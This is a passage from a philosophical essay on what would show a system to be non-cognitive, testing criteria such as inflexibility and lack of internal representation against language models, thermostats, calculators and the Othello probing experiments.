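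Millière and Buckner cite evidence of similar competition in reasoning. Some language models have a general circuit for syllogisms, but other parts of the network can override it when a valid conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world.

Comparisons with people can mislead for the same reasons. One study found that people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did at least as well as the people.

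People could use the distinction to excuse every failure, and a dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell when the excuse is justified. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE (MNQ). Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar order, which the models do badly. Mitchell answered that people solve them without counting. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb, because people must at least keep track of how many steps to take, which is easy when they can look back at the new alphabet.

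An excuse of this kind is convincing only if someone can test it. If a model miscounts letters because its input is split into tokens, it should do better when it gets the letters one at a time, and if it doesn't, the excuse was wrong. Hu and Frank's experiment is persuasive because performance improved when they removed the extra demand.

Competence in Millière and Rathkopf's sense also differs from cognition. They say that a model with a lookup table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new sums, but that a network with a general method could be competent. By that definition, a calculator is also competent at addition. An inflationist who shows that a model's failure was only one of performance has answered the robustness argument, but hasn't yet distinguished the model from a calculator.

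### Human mistakes

People also make mistakes that look rigid. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to a failure of language models on a well-known riddle. A father and son are in a car crash, and the father dies. In hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given the same answer to altered versions in which the mother died in the crash, or in which the surgeon was emphatically described as a man. In both cases, a familiar question seems to have prompted the usual answer before the details were checked.

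People are more likely to accept an invalid argument, such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", if they believe its conclusion. Millière and Buckner report that language models show the same tendency and are less confident on problems that take people longer to solve.

Cappelen and Dever use such parallels to accuse sceptics of the *performance–existence fallacy*, the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks cognitive capacities. Children make things up, contradict themselves and answer questions with irrelevant remarks, but no one doubts that they think. Cappelen and Dever conclude that any minimum level of performance for having beliefs or plans must be low enough for an eight-year-old to meet.

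They accept that some failures are worse than that. In one study of planning, GPT-3 produced workable plans for rearranging coloured blocks about 1% of the time, compared with 78% for people. But they point out that a later model did substantially better. They also suggest that GPT-3 may have failed because it couldn't keep track of where the blocks were, rather than because it couldn't plan.

Cappelen and Dever's own experiments with a river-crossing puzzle give mixed results. In the original puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. When Cappelen and Dever made the boat big enough for everything, ChatGPT still gave the long solution to the original. After they told it to read carefully and not assume that it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the boat. People who fall for the Moses illusion usually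 recover in the same way. But in another version, the grain would also eat the fox. That version has no solution, because the farmer's first trip always leaves two things behind, one of which eats the other. ChatGPT kept switching plans without noticing that the puzzle was impossible, which is harder to explain as careless reading.

The comparison with children is also weaker than it seems. We have many reasons to believe that a child thinks, including the child's behaviour outside conversation and the similarity between the child's brain and ours, so a few absurd answers do little to weaken that belief. For a language model, the main evidence that it can plan is that it produces good plans, so bad plans weaken the case more. In the formula above, the language model starts with lower odds, and there is less other evidence to restore them.

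Poor performance can be evidence against a capacity, so the word "fallacy" is too strong. But Cappelen and Dever are right that particular failures don't show that a system has no mind at all. They also rely on inflexibility when they deny that ELIZA simulates conversation well enough to count. They argue that ELIZA is confined to one domain and hardly adapts to what people say to it, whereas a language model can produce almost any kind of text and responds to fine details. That may well be the right distinction, but they do not say how much flexibility is enough.

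### Games without instructions

Millière and Buckner discuss a subtler criticism, that language models only *interpolate*. On this view, models can solve problems that are similar but not identical to those in their training data, but cannot *extrapolate* to problems unlike any of them. Changing the names in a familiar problem doesn't test this very well. A better test would be a task for which the training data offered little preparation.

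The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs such tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test is a set of small interactive games without instructions. Players must act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. When the test was released, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

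That result soon went out of date. In July 2026 the foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, and in September it reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra's score was obtained with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and carries out its moves. This harness is the same for every company's model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model during a game. Both scores are for the same model, so the difference between them is not progress over time.

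The September results are strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can't deal with unfamiliar interactive tasks. Developers may have trained the newer models on similar games, which would make the tested games less unfamiliar. But if a person practised some games and then did well at others, we would call that transfer.

The scores are weaker evidence about cognition. A high score removes one reason to call a system non-cognitive, and the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence. A low score, such as the March models' 0.50%, does not show that a system is non-cognitive. A newborn baby or a dog would presumably also score close to zero, and both perceive things.

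The two harnesses raise a further problem for the criterion. To apply it, we need to know whether the flexible system is the network alone or the network together with the software that manages its information. A similar question arises when someone uses pencil and paper to solve a problem they couldn't solve in their head. We usually credit the person with the solution, but we also accept that they needed the paper.

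### Fixed weights

Developers normally stop adjusting a model's weights before the public uses it. Someone might conclude that the finished model can't learn and is therefore as rigid as a thermostat. Cappelen and Dever quote Newport, who describes ChatGPT as "applying the exact same rules for each mechanistic act of grammatical production".

If w stands for the weights, the model's next output depends on

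f(w, text so far)

A chatbot's weights stay the same during a conversation, but the text it processes grows with every message. If you invent a game in which a "dax" scores three points and a "wug" loses one, the chatbot can keep score for the rest of the conversation, even though no document in its training data contained the rules. Induction heads are one known mechanism by which earlier text affects later predictions in this way.

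A critic can object that this isn't real learning, because the system loses the rules of the game once the text is gone. Many chatbots now save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, but the critic may say that a person who has to reread their notes every morning hasn't learned what is in them. That is a reasonable use of the word "learn", but it doesn't help to show that the system is non-cognitive, because a person needs cognition to read notes and act on them.

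Human amnesia makes it doubtful that cognition requires lasting learning. Henry Molaison, who formed hardly any new memories after his surgery, could still hold a conversation and reason about what was in front of him. He isn't a perfect parallel to a system with no lasting learning, since he got better at some skills with practice, such as tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. But we accept that someone is working out a sum without first checking whether they will remember it later.

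The inflationist can't rely on learning within a conversation either. Block's conversation machine also takes everything said so far into account, so it could keep score in the invented game. Some modern thermostats also learn a heating schedule from when people turn the heat up and down, but few people would call them cognitive for that reason.

The table shows how the six systems compare.

| System | Does it learn? | Can a small change defeat it? | Can it take on a new kind of task? |
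|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | It has no task | No |
| Thermostat | Usually not | Yes; a lamp beside it is enough | No |
| Lookup table | No | Not if someone has stored an answer for the new case | Only if someone has stored the answers |
| Digger wasp | Yes | Sometimes | Only to a small extent, as far as anyone knows |
| Language model | In training, and arguably within a conversation | Sometimes, though less often in stronger models | Recent ones can, with suitable software |
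| Human | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |

An inability to take on new kinds of task is the closest thing to a shared standard. It covers the rock, the calculator and the ordinary thermostat but not people, and both sides can test for it. The lookup table is a difficult case because it could have an answer ready for any task posed in words. The wasp is another, because she can do very little outside her usual way of life but does remember her nests. It is also hard to say how different a task must be to count as new.

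### Rigid perception

Human perception is partly rigid too. If you look at the inside of a hollow mask from a few steps away, it seems to bulge towards you like an ordinary face. Cappelen and Dever explain that the visual system treats objects as probably convex, which is nearly always correct. The illusion usually returns each time you look, even when you know the mask is hollow, yet seeing a face is a standard example of a cognitive process.

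A defender of the criterion could answer that it applies to whole systems. The viewer can walk round the mask, touch it and conclude that it is hollow, so the viewer is flexible even if one part of their vision isn't. On this reading the criterion doesn't count people as non-cognitive, but one rigid process is also not enough to show that a wasp or a chatbot is non-cognitive.

The defender might add that rigid vision counts as cognitive only because more flexible processes use its results. On that view, an animal whose every reaction to light was fixed could not see anything, however finely it distinguished shapes and distances. It seems at least as natural to say that the animal sees well but can respond to what it sees in only a few ways.

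## Lack of internal representation as the criterion

One criterion is that a system is non-cognitive if it has no internal representations. An internal representation is an inner state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour because of what it stands for. For example, if someone has moved your car, your memory of where you parked is wrong but still sends you to the old spot. An animal that sees well but can respond in only a few ways seems to differ from a machine that merely reacts to light, and a common suggestion is that this is because something inside the animal stands for the shapes and distances in front of it.

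In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman comes close to claiming that both sides of the debate already accept a standard of this kind. Yetman calls it "reasonably uncontroversial" that representations are central to language use, reasoning and abstract problem solving, and proposes this as common ground. A model that instead only memorised patterns from its training text and looked up its answers, choosing among them partly at random, would be a poor candidate for cognition. Yetman argues that language models use representations at least some of the time, but takes no position on whether they represent the world or only text, or whether their representations amount to beliefs or understanding.

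This common ground covers only higher cognition, so it is too narrow to support the criterion. Yetman allows that organisms manage some tasks by reflex or by continuous feedback. A system without representations might therefore be unable to reason but still have some simpler cognitive process, and so count as cognitive. This may not matter much in disputes about chatbots, which are mostly about reasoning and understanding.

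### Yetman's four conditions

Machine-learning researchers use "representation" for almost any inner state between a network's input and its output. In that sense, it is trivial that language models have representations. Yetman proposes something stricter. An inner state R of a system S represents a feature z if:

1. *Information*: R carries information about z.
2. *Exploitability*: S can use that information.
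3. *Behaviour*: using it enables S to behave robustly in matters that involve z.
4. *Role*: R plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The first condition relies on a standard measure called mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z, measured in bits, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Suppose z is the language of a text, with English and French equally likely, so H(z) is 1 bit. A state that always differs between the two languages leaves no uncertainty and carries 1 bit. A state that matches the language nine times out of ten carries about 0.53 bits. The condition requires only that a state carry more than zero bits, so it is much weaker than Dretske's demand for certainty.

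Yetman explains the other conditions with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets, and also about which ink the printer had in stock. A driver has a use only for the street information, so the map represents only the streets. Someone who could use the map only to soak up spilled milk would not be using it as a representation. Behaviour is robust if it would persist despite small changes in circumstances, as when a driver with a map can reach the same place from many starting points.

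These conditions do not require that a representation can be wrong, although a similar account by Jacqueline Harding (2023) does. Yetman argues that accuracy and success are separate. A driver who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who never leaves them. Accuracy and success are indeed separate, but this shows only that success is a poor test of accuracy. If a state could not be wrong about z, it is hard to see why we should say that it represents z rather than merely accompanies it.

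A bigger problem for a deflationist is that Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient for representation and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. A system that fails them may therefore still have representations. Anyone who wants to call a system non-cognitive because it lacks representations needs a necessary condition, and Yetman doubts that anyone can give a full conceptual analysis of representation.

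### New cases

A lookup table fails on any input that isn't stored in it, so an obvious test is to give a model cases it can't have memorised.

In 2022, Yetman reports, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed a language model 60 pairs of colour codes and names. Each code gave the amounts of red, green and blue, so [255, 165, 0] went with "orange". They then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time. Next, they changed which code went with which name, but kept the distances and directions between the colours the same. Pairs that the model had memorised in training could no longer help, but it still scored 36%. When they paired codes and names at random, it scored only 13%.

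The model had apparently picked up the structure of the colour space, though its scores were modest and might have been higher if the marking had accepted "wine" for "dark red". But success on new cases is behaviour, and Yetman denies that any behaviour proves that a system has a representation. In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home by a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, a trip she has never made from there. If she arrives with the children, she may have had a map in her head, but she may also have tried every road in turn or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. If she fails, she may have had a perfect map but met roadworks. Researchers therefore have to examine a system's internal workings to find out whether it has a representation.

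### Probing and intervention

One way to look inside a network is to train a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read information from its inner states. Suppose researchers want to know whether the first layer of a translation model carries information about the language of its input. They give the model many sentences in English and French and record the layer's numbers, h, for each one. Then they train the probe to guess the language from h alone. The simplest probes just take a weighted sum:

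score for French = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

If the probe learns to predict the information accurately, the layer carries that information. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might compute the answer itself, by a method unavailable to the rest of the translation model. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but the child's failure wouldn't show that the clues were useless. Similarly, one failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

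A successful probe may have found something other than what researchers were looking for. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the internal states of a model with 30 billion parameters. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate, depending on the set of statements. On negated versions of the statements, their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned some feature that went with truth in the original sets but not elsewhere. Yetman replies that the states still carried information about truth indirectly, as cells in the visual cortex carry information about objects by way of patterns of light on the retina. On this view the states still meet the information condition, but it remains open what they represent, and anyone who claims that a model tracks truth needs to settle that question.

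Probing also can't show that the model uses the information, which is the purpose of interventions. Researchers change the state, for example by adding a list of numbers v to it,

h′ = h + v

and see whether the output changes in a way that fits the supposed content. If a state represents parts of speech, then damaging it should make the model worse at grammar. If the damage only made the model confuse dogs with horses, the state would not be doing that job. When nothing changes, another part of the network may be doing the same work, as sometimes happens with induction heads. Researchers can check this by running the model again on the same input with different parts disabled.

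### The Othello network

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, and a disc may have changed colour many times since it was played.

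Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same general type as a language model on millions of transcripts of Othello games. Each transcript was a sequence of squares, such as A4, E6, B3, with no information about the rules or the board. When the network continued a game, its moves were legal up to 99.99% of the time. They then retrained it on games that excluded a quarter of the game tree, the branching structure of all possible games. On ordinary games, including many positions that were not in its training data, 99.98% of its moves were legal. Yetman points out that a stored list of games could not explain this result.

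Li and colleagues also trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Only the more complex, non-linear probes succeeded. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simple linear probe was enough when the categories were "mine" for the discs of the player about to move, "yours" for the opponent's, and "empty".

A little arithmetic shows why the categories matter. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

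c = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t in any proportion, but it can't multiply them. So if the network tracks m and t, a linear probe will find "mine" and "yours" easily and miss "black" and "white". A researcher who used only linear probes and tested only for the two colours might have concluded that the network had no clear record of the board.

Nanda and colleagues then chose a square and added numbers to the network's inner states at each layer so that they represented the square as "mine" instead of "yours", or the reverse. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The list of moves it had received was unchanged, so it was now choosing moves for a position that the game had never reached. The experiment also provides what Yetman's conditions leave out, a case in which the inner record of the game was wrong and the network's choices were wrong as a result.

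The network doesn't always depend on this record. Late in a game, it often computes its next move before it has finished computing the board, most likely because nearly every empty square is a legal move by then. The network also plays nothing but Othello, so these experiments show only that training on sequences can produce an inner model of what produces them. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether a chatbot has such a model of any particular subject.

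### Representations alongside shortcuts

Some of that evidence comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot released in 2024. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks down a model's inner states into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes one feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. It responded most strongly only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the chatbot answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Another group reported in 2025 that a feature for eyes responded to the word in several languages, to the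 colon in ":)", and to lines of computer code that draw eyes.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that features like these serve some of the same functions that concepts serve for people. They acknowledge the objection that any efficient predictor will have inner variables that correlate with whatever produced the data, so correlation alone doesn't make a feature represent a bridge. The intervention partly answers this objection by showing that the model uses the feature.

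Beckmann and Queloz also accept much of what deflationists say, including that language models memorise passages, learn how often words occur in sequence, and use shortcuts based on shallow correlations. They recommend asking which mechanism is responsible for a given task, because a single model has many working in parallel. In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer. Another worked like a small table, in which a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 gave a sum ending in 5. Together they produced 95.

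This makes it hard to classify whole systems with Yetman's contrast. Using a table of last digits is lookup, but the table has at most 100 entries and is part of a method that works for numbers the model has never added before.

Shortcuts also make it uncertain which states count as representations. BERT, a language model from 2018, often judged that one sentence implied another if the first contained all the words of the second. By that rule, "The dog chased the cat" implies "The cat chased the dog". The rule worked well on some standard tests and very badly on a test designed to expose it. Yetman concludes that whether a state that encodes such a shortcut enables *robust* behaviour depends on the task and the environment, and that no single threshold applies to every case. The representation criterion therefore has the same problem as the inflexibility criterion, which is that nobody has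 said how much variation a system has to cope with.

### The Watt governor

A more basic objection is that cognition may not need representations. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder presented part of a steam engine as a model for how cognition might work without them, though he didn't claim that the device itself thinks.

The eighteenth-century engineer James Watt needed to keep an engine's flywheel turning at a steady speed. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, explains how Watt's governor does this:

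1. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle.
2. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends are attached to the spindle. As it turns faster, the arms swing outwards and rise.
3. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. When the arms rise, the valve partly closes, so less steam reaches the engine and the flywheel slows down.
4. When the flywheel turns too slowly, the arms drop, the valve opens and the engine speeds up.

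Van Gelder contrasted this with a device that a programmer might design, which would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. That device would need a symbol for the speed. The governor has no symbols and no separate steps, and van Gelder described it with an equation for the angle θ of the arms:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

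Here ω is the speed of the engine, n depends on the gearing, l is the length of the arms, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r depends on friction. When the arms have settled at an angle, nothing is changing, and the equation reduces to

cos θ = g / (l n²ω²)

With arms half a metre long, their angle is about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times. So at a steady speed, the angle carries information about how fast the engine is running.

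Van Gelder nevertheless denied that the angle *represents* the speed. He argued that describing a system in terms of representations should help explain it, and that standard explanations of the governor don't use them. He also pointed out that each angle corresponds to a single speed only once the arms have settled. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind, so the same angle can occur at different speeds.

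Bechtel replies that engineers can invoke a representation without using the word, as long as their explanation relies on one thing standing in for another. He thinks it does. The flywheel, the arms and the valve work on different principles: steam pressure against the engine's load drives the flywheel, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed affects the valve only through the arms, so the angle of the arms carries information about the speed, which the valve uses. Bechtel therefore counts the angle as a representation, though he admits it isn't a very interesting one. The lag may even help his case, because an angle that hasn't yet caught up with the engine is plausibly a misrepresentation.

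*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) describes the Watt governor in terms of active inference, a theory on which brains predict their sensory input and act to make those predictions come true. If the theory can also describe a governor, then fitting the theory does not distinguish systems that have internal representations from systems that don't. As the title suggests, the predictions may be part of an observer's description of the governor rather than something inside it.

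Yetman's conditions appear to support Bechtel. The arms' angle carries information about the engine's speed, the valve uses that information, the engine keeps its speed under many different loads, and the arms are part of the mechanism that keeps it steady. The same reasoning applies to the metal strip in a thermostat. It also applies to a calculator, because Yetman lets the represented feature be anything, including a feature of the system's input, and the calculator's circuits register which digits someone has entered. Yetman mentions feedback loops as an alternative to representation, but none of the four conditions rules them out.

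Even a lookup table may have internal representations. Yetman says that the program that translates "kitty" by finding the closest stored word represents pairs of letters. If matching pairs of letters counts as representing them, then matching a whole word should presumably count as representing the word. Yetman could answer that a table requiring exact matches isn't robust, because it fails on any new input. But that answer wouldn't rule out Block's conversation machine, because its table already covers anything that anyone types.

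### More than a relay

The philosopher William Ramsey thinks that many theories count too many things as representations. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he challenged their defenders to say what a state does *as a representation* that a mere causal relay would not do. For example, the firing pin in a gun responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks that it represents the trigger. Yetman quotes his later complaint that the representational theory of mind is turning into a theory about whatever is causally relevant to the processing, "an utterly vacuous outlook".

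Bechtel's reply that the arms of the Watt governor represent the flywheel's speed faces a serious problem. The arms connect the flywheel to the valve much as a firing pin connects the trigger to the cartridge, and a firing pin doesn't seem to represent anything. A defender could say that Watt chose the arms because their angle varies with the speed, but a gunsmith chooses a firing pin for the same kind of reason, because it moves when the trigger does.

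Ramsey was more sympathetic to states that work like a map or a model. The parts of a map correspond to the parts of a place, and the relations between the map's parts let someone work out a route that nobody has drawn. The Othello network's record of the board is a good candidate for such a state, because it does something that a relay with one input and one output couldn't. Changing one disc in the record affects which moves the network treats as legal on several other squares, and which squares these are depends on the rest of the board.

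We could therefore tighten the criterion to say that a system is non-cognitive if nothing inside it works as a map or model. The thermostat and the governor would then count as non-cognitive, since the thermostat's strip and the governor's arm each register only one quantity. The calculator might not meet this criterion, though, because its circuit states combine in the same way as the numbers they correspond to. When it adds, for example, the states for 7 and 5 lead to the state for 12. That looks like a model of arithmetic, and it lets the calculator give answers that nobody has stored.

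### Content that does not come from interpreters

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa propose a condition that would exclude the calculator. In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), they argued against the idea that a notebook could literally be part of someone's memory. In their view, cognition involves *non-derived content*, which doesn't depend on how people interpret or use a thing. The marks in a notebook have only derived content, because they get their meaning from the conventions of the people who read and write them. The same seems true of a calculator, whose display would show a list of dates if everyone agreed to read it that way.

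This condition explains well why a system that fails it would be non-cognitive. If a calculation has only the meaning we give it, then we, rather than the system, are thinking about numbers.

Searle draws a similar distinction, which Cappelen and Dever discuss. When he says that he is thirsty, he reports a state that really is about drinking, but when he says that his lawn is thirsty, he is speaking metaphorically. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" has meaning, but only because of the people who speak French. Emma Borg accepts that the output of language models is meaningful but denies that the models have original content of their own, and suggests that it may therefore make no sense to say that they think.

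Cappelen and Dever answer that much human thought has derived content too. Their character Alex thinks that quarks come in three colours. She could think this only after learning words whose meanings other people had already settled. Even what her perceptions are about depends on evolution, which is also outside her. They argue that if an outside origin doesn't prevent Alex from having beliefs, it can't prevent a language model from having them.

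The quark example is good, but the perception example is weaker. Evolution is outside Alex, but it isn't an interpreter, and the states of her visual system are about edges or faces without anyone having to interpret them that way. Adams and Aizawa can accept that content often comes from outside, as long as it doesn't depend on interpretation.

For a language model, the question is then whether training resembles evolution or interpretation. Developers choose the text and the target, but nobody assigned a meaning to the states inside the Othello network. Researchers discovered those states afterwards, and the categories they first tried fitted the network poorly. That is some reason to think that the meaning of the network's record of the board isn't derived from us. But the network would have developed the same states if someone had replaced the name of each square with the name of a different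 playing card. So although the record's structure doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, interpretation might still be what makes it about *Othello* rather than a card game with the same structure.

### Whether inspection can decide

Cappelen and Dever also reject the method. They hold that finding an internal representation by inspecting a network is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state.

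The argument begins with a puzzle about how many ways a four-person race can end if exactly two runners tie. There are six ways to choose the pair who tie and six ways to order the pair and the other two runners, so there are 36 possible results. Claude can answer "36" without showing any steps. A sceptic might say that Claude hasn't reasoned unless the steps took place inside it, and that people find only linear algebra there.

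To show that inner steps aren't necessary, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with the full rules of grammar. She normally speaks without using it, by taking a sentence from memory and changing a few words, but the module occasionally checks her habits and corrects them. A brain scan taken while she was speaking would show only the rough habits, yet they think she is still following the rules. They add that a linguist standing beside her could do the module's job just as well, so some of what makes it true that she follows the rules could be outside her head.

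It is debatable whether the speaker's use of a rule in such a case would be a step of reasoning or only behaviour that the rules had shaped. But if Cappelen and Dever are right, even a complete search that found no representations wouldn't show that a system is non-cognitive. Yetman's contrast would also be in the wrong place, because the speaker gets by mostly on memorised sentences.

Cappelen and Dever give the example of a network that identifies animals in pictures. Researchers find the image that most strongly activates one unit, see that it looks like a dog's snout and conclude that the unit detects snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the image is just a pattern of pixels, which the researchers themselves described as a snout. Similarly, they argue, if a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, nobody would infer that you were thinking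 about Argentina.

The warning against naming a feature by looking at a picture is fair, but it has less force against the Othello experiments, where the evidence doesn't depend on what anything looks like. Nanda and colleagues correctly predicted how a particular change would affect the network's moves. An equivalent experiment on Aristotle would be to activate the pattern and see whether he started talking about Buenos Aires.

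The table shows how the three versions of the criterion apply to the six systems. Here "no" means non-cognitive.

| System | Some state meets Yetman's conditions | Something inside works as a map or model (Ramsey) | Some state has non-derived content (Adams and Aizawa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Apparently yes | No | Disputed, since a designer chose the strip |
| Lookup table | Arguably | No | No |
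| Digger wasp | Yes | Probably, when she keeps track of several nests | Yes, on most accounts |
| Language model | Yes, in some processes | Yes for the Othello network; less certain for chatbots | Disputed |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three versions classifies humans as non-cognitive, as several earlier criteria did. The first test, covering the agreed non-cognitive cases, is harder to meet. Only the requirement of non-derived content classifies both the rock and the calculator as non-cognitive, and it will also be the hardest to apply to a language model without first taking a side in the debate. Researchers can check Yetman's conditions and look for map-like states by experiment, whatever they think about machine cognition, but the calculator probably meets both requirements, so neither version would classify it as non-cognitive.

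A lack of representations is usually thought to exclude cognition because remembering and planning concern things that aren't present. Someone planning a route to a school she can't see, for example, needs something in her that stands in for the school. This reason doesn't apply to a frog snapping at a fly, because the fly is right in front of it. Bechtel cites experiments from 1959 which found cells in the frog's retina that fire when small dark shapes move past, and he counts these cells as representing bugs. But someone who agrees with van Gelder can say that the frog sees the fly without anything standing in for it.

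## Lists of examples, clusters of properties and degrees of cognition

The criteria of causation, mechanism, simplicity, inflexibility and lack of representation all run into difficult cases, but people can classify easy cases, such as remembering and sneezing, without any of them. Perhaps the two sides of the debate could use a list of examples instead, with remembering, reasoning and planning as cognitive and sneezing, digesting and rusting as non-cognitive. They would then classify each new case by the examples it most resembles.

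We can classify a new brand of calculator by comparing it with a list of examples, because it resembles the older calculators in every way that might matter. A language model resembles a person in its conversation and a calculator in its hardware, and the list doesn't show which resemblance counts. Philosophers who want a mark of the cognitive hope that a definition would show this. They hope it would also help scientists decide whether to study plants and bacteria as cognitive systems, and which ways of studying cognition deserve time and money.

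### Why a definition is hard to find

A sceptic can accept all the clear examples and still argue that no definition is currently available. The argument has two parts, because a definition might capture either the everyday notion of cognition or a scientific one.

People don't seem to share a single everyday notion of cognition. Gabriele Trovato and Friederike Eyssel reported in 2017 that Italian high-school students were more willing than Japanese students to attribute mental capacities such as planning to androids. In a Swiss survey from 2005, 44% of people thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56% thought they weren't. Both studies were about robots, though, and people who disagree about robots may still agree that rocks are non-cognitive.

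According to prototype theory in psychology, people remember the typical features of a category, and according to exemplar theory they remember particular members. Either way, they classify a new thing by its overall similarity to what they remember, so no single feature is necessary. A penguin, for example, is a bird although it can't fly. If the everyday concept of cognition works like this, it has no necessary conditions to discover. Even if it had them, scientists might find the definition unhelpful, because they have already had to divide everyday categories such as memory and vision into several processes.

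The scientific half of the argument starts from the divisions within cognitive science. Some researchers treat cognition as the manipulation of symbols, some as activity in neural networks, and others as a changing pattern that includes the body and its surroundings. Their theories imply different definitions of cognition, some of which contradict one another. For example, some imply that cognition requires representations, and others that it doesn't.

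Evidence is unlikely to settle the matter soon, because the two camps can describe the same brain cells either as representing something or as merely passing on its effects. Arguments rarely end a research tradition either. Behaviourism survived Noam Chomsky's attack, and neural network research survived a severe critique by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969. Even researchers within one tradition disagree. Two groups that both use active inference, the theory that brains predict their sensory input, proposed different marks of the cognitive in 2020 and 2021. One requires a sophisticated ability to consider what would happen under other circumstances, which many organisms lack, while the other requires only a kind of anticipation found in nearly all living things.

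Joining all the definitions with "or" would only let every laboratory carry on as before. The sceptic's conclusion is provisional, since the traditions might merge or one might replace the others. But anyone content to wait for that has little reason to look for a definition now.

### Whether a standard of non-cognition escapes the argument

A standard of non-cognition requires less than a definition of cognition, but anyone who accepts such a standard also accepts a necessary condition of cognition. The first half of the argument therefore still applies, and if the everyday concept has no individually necessary features, no single property will work as the standard.

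Similarity leaves room for a different kind of standard. Suppose f₁ to fₙ are the typical features of cognition, and that a thing counts as cognitive if it has enough of them. Then:

if x has none of f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, then x does not have C.

No one feature is necessary here, but having at least one of them is.

The disagreement among scientists also does less damage than it does to a definition. Write Cᵢ for the set of systems that tradition i counts as cognitive. The systems that every tradition excludes are those outside

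C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ

The long definition joined with "or" does not help us choose between traditions, but it does identify the systems that all of them consider non-cognitive. Its weakness is that a new tradition can broaden the definition and so shorten the list of these systems, as research on *minimal cognition*, the simplest processes that might deserve the name, has done.

### Bacteria, slime moulds and plants

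The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a roughly straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so on average it moves towards food. To detect a rise, it has to compare the current concentration with a recent one. Its receptors carry chemical tags that take a few seconds to adjust to a new concentration, so the tags keep a brief record of the old one.

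Pamela Lyon, in *The Cognitive Cell* (2015), argues that bacterial behaviour deserves study as cognition. Marc van Duijn, Fred Keijzer and Daan Franken had defended a narrower view in 2006. They held that a bacterium's coordination of sensing and movement is cognition, but that its adjustments to its own metabolism, such as making different enzymes for a different sugar, are not yet cognition. By itself, this condition would also seem to make Braitenberg's toy vehicle cognitive, because it turns towards a lamp. Adding that the movement must help keep a living body alive would exclude the toy.

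The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that can spread over many centimetres. It leaves a trail of slime and tends to avoid places that already have slime. In 2012, Chris Reid and colleagues put slime moulds in front of a U-shaped barrier with food behind it. The slime moulds got past the barrier much more often on a clean surface than on one the researchers had already coated with slime, where a new trail could not mark where they had been. Reid and colleagues described the trail as an external memory.

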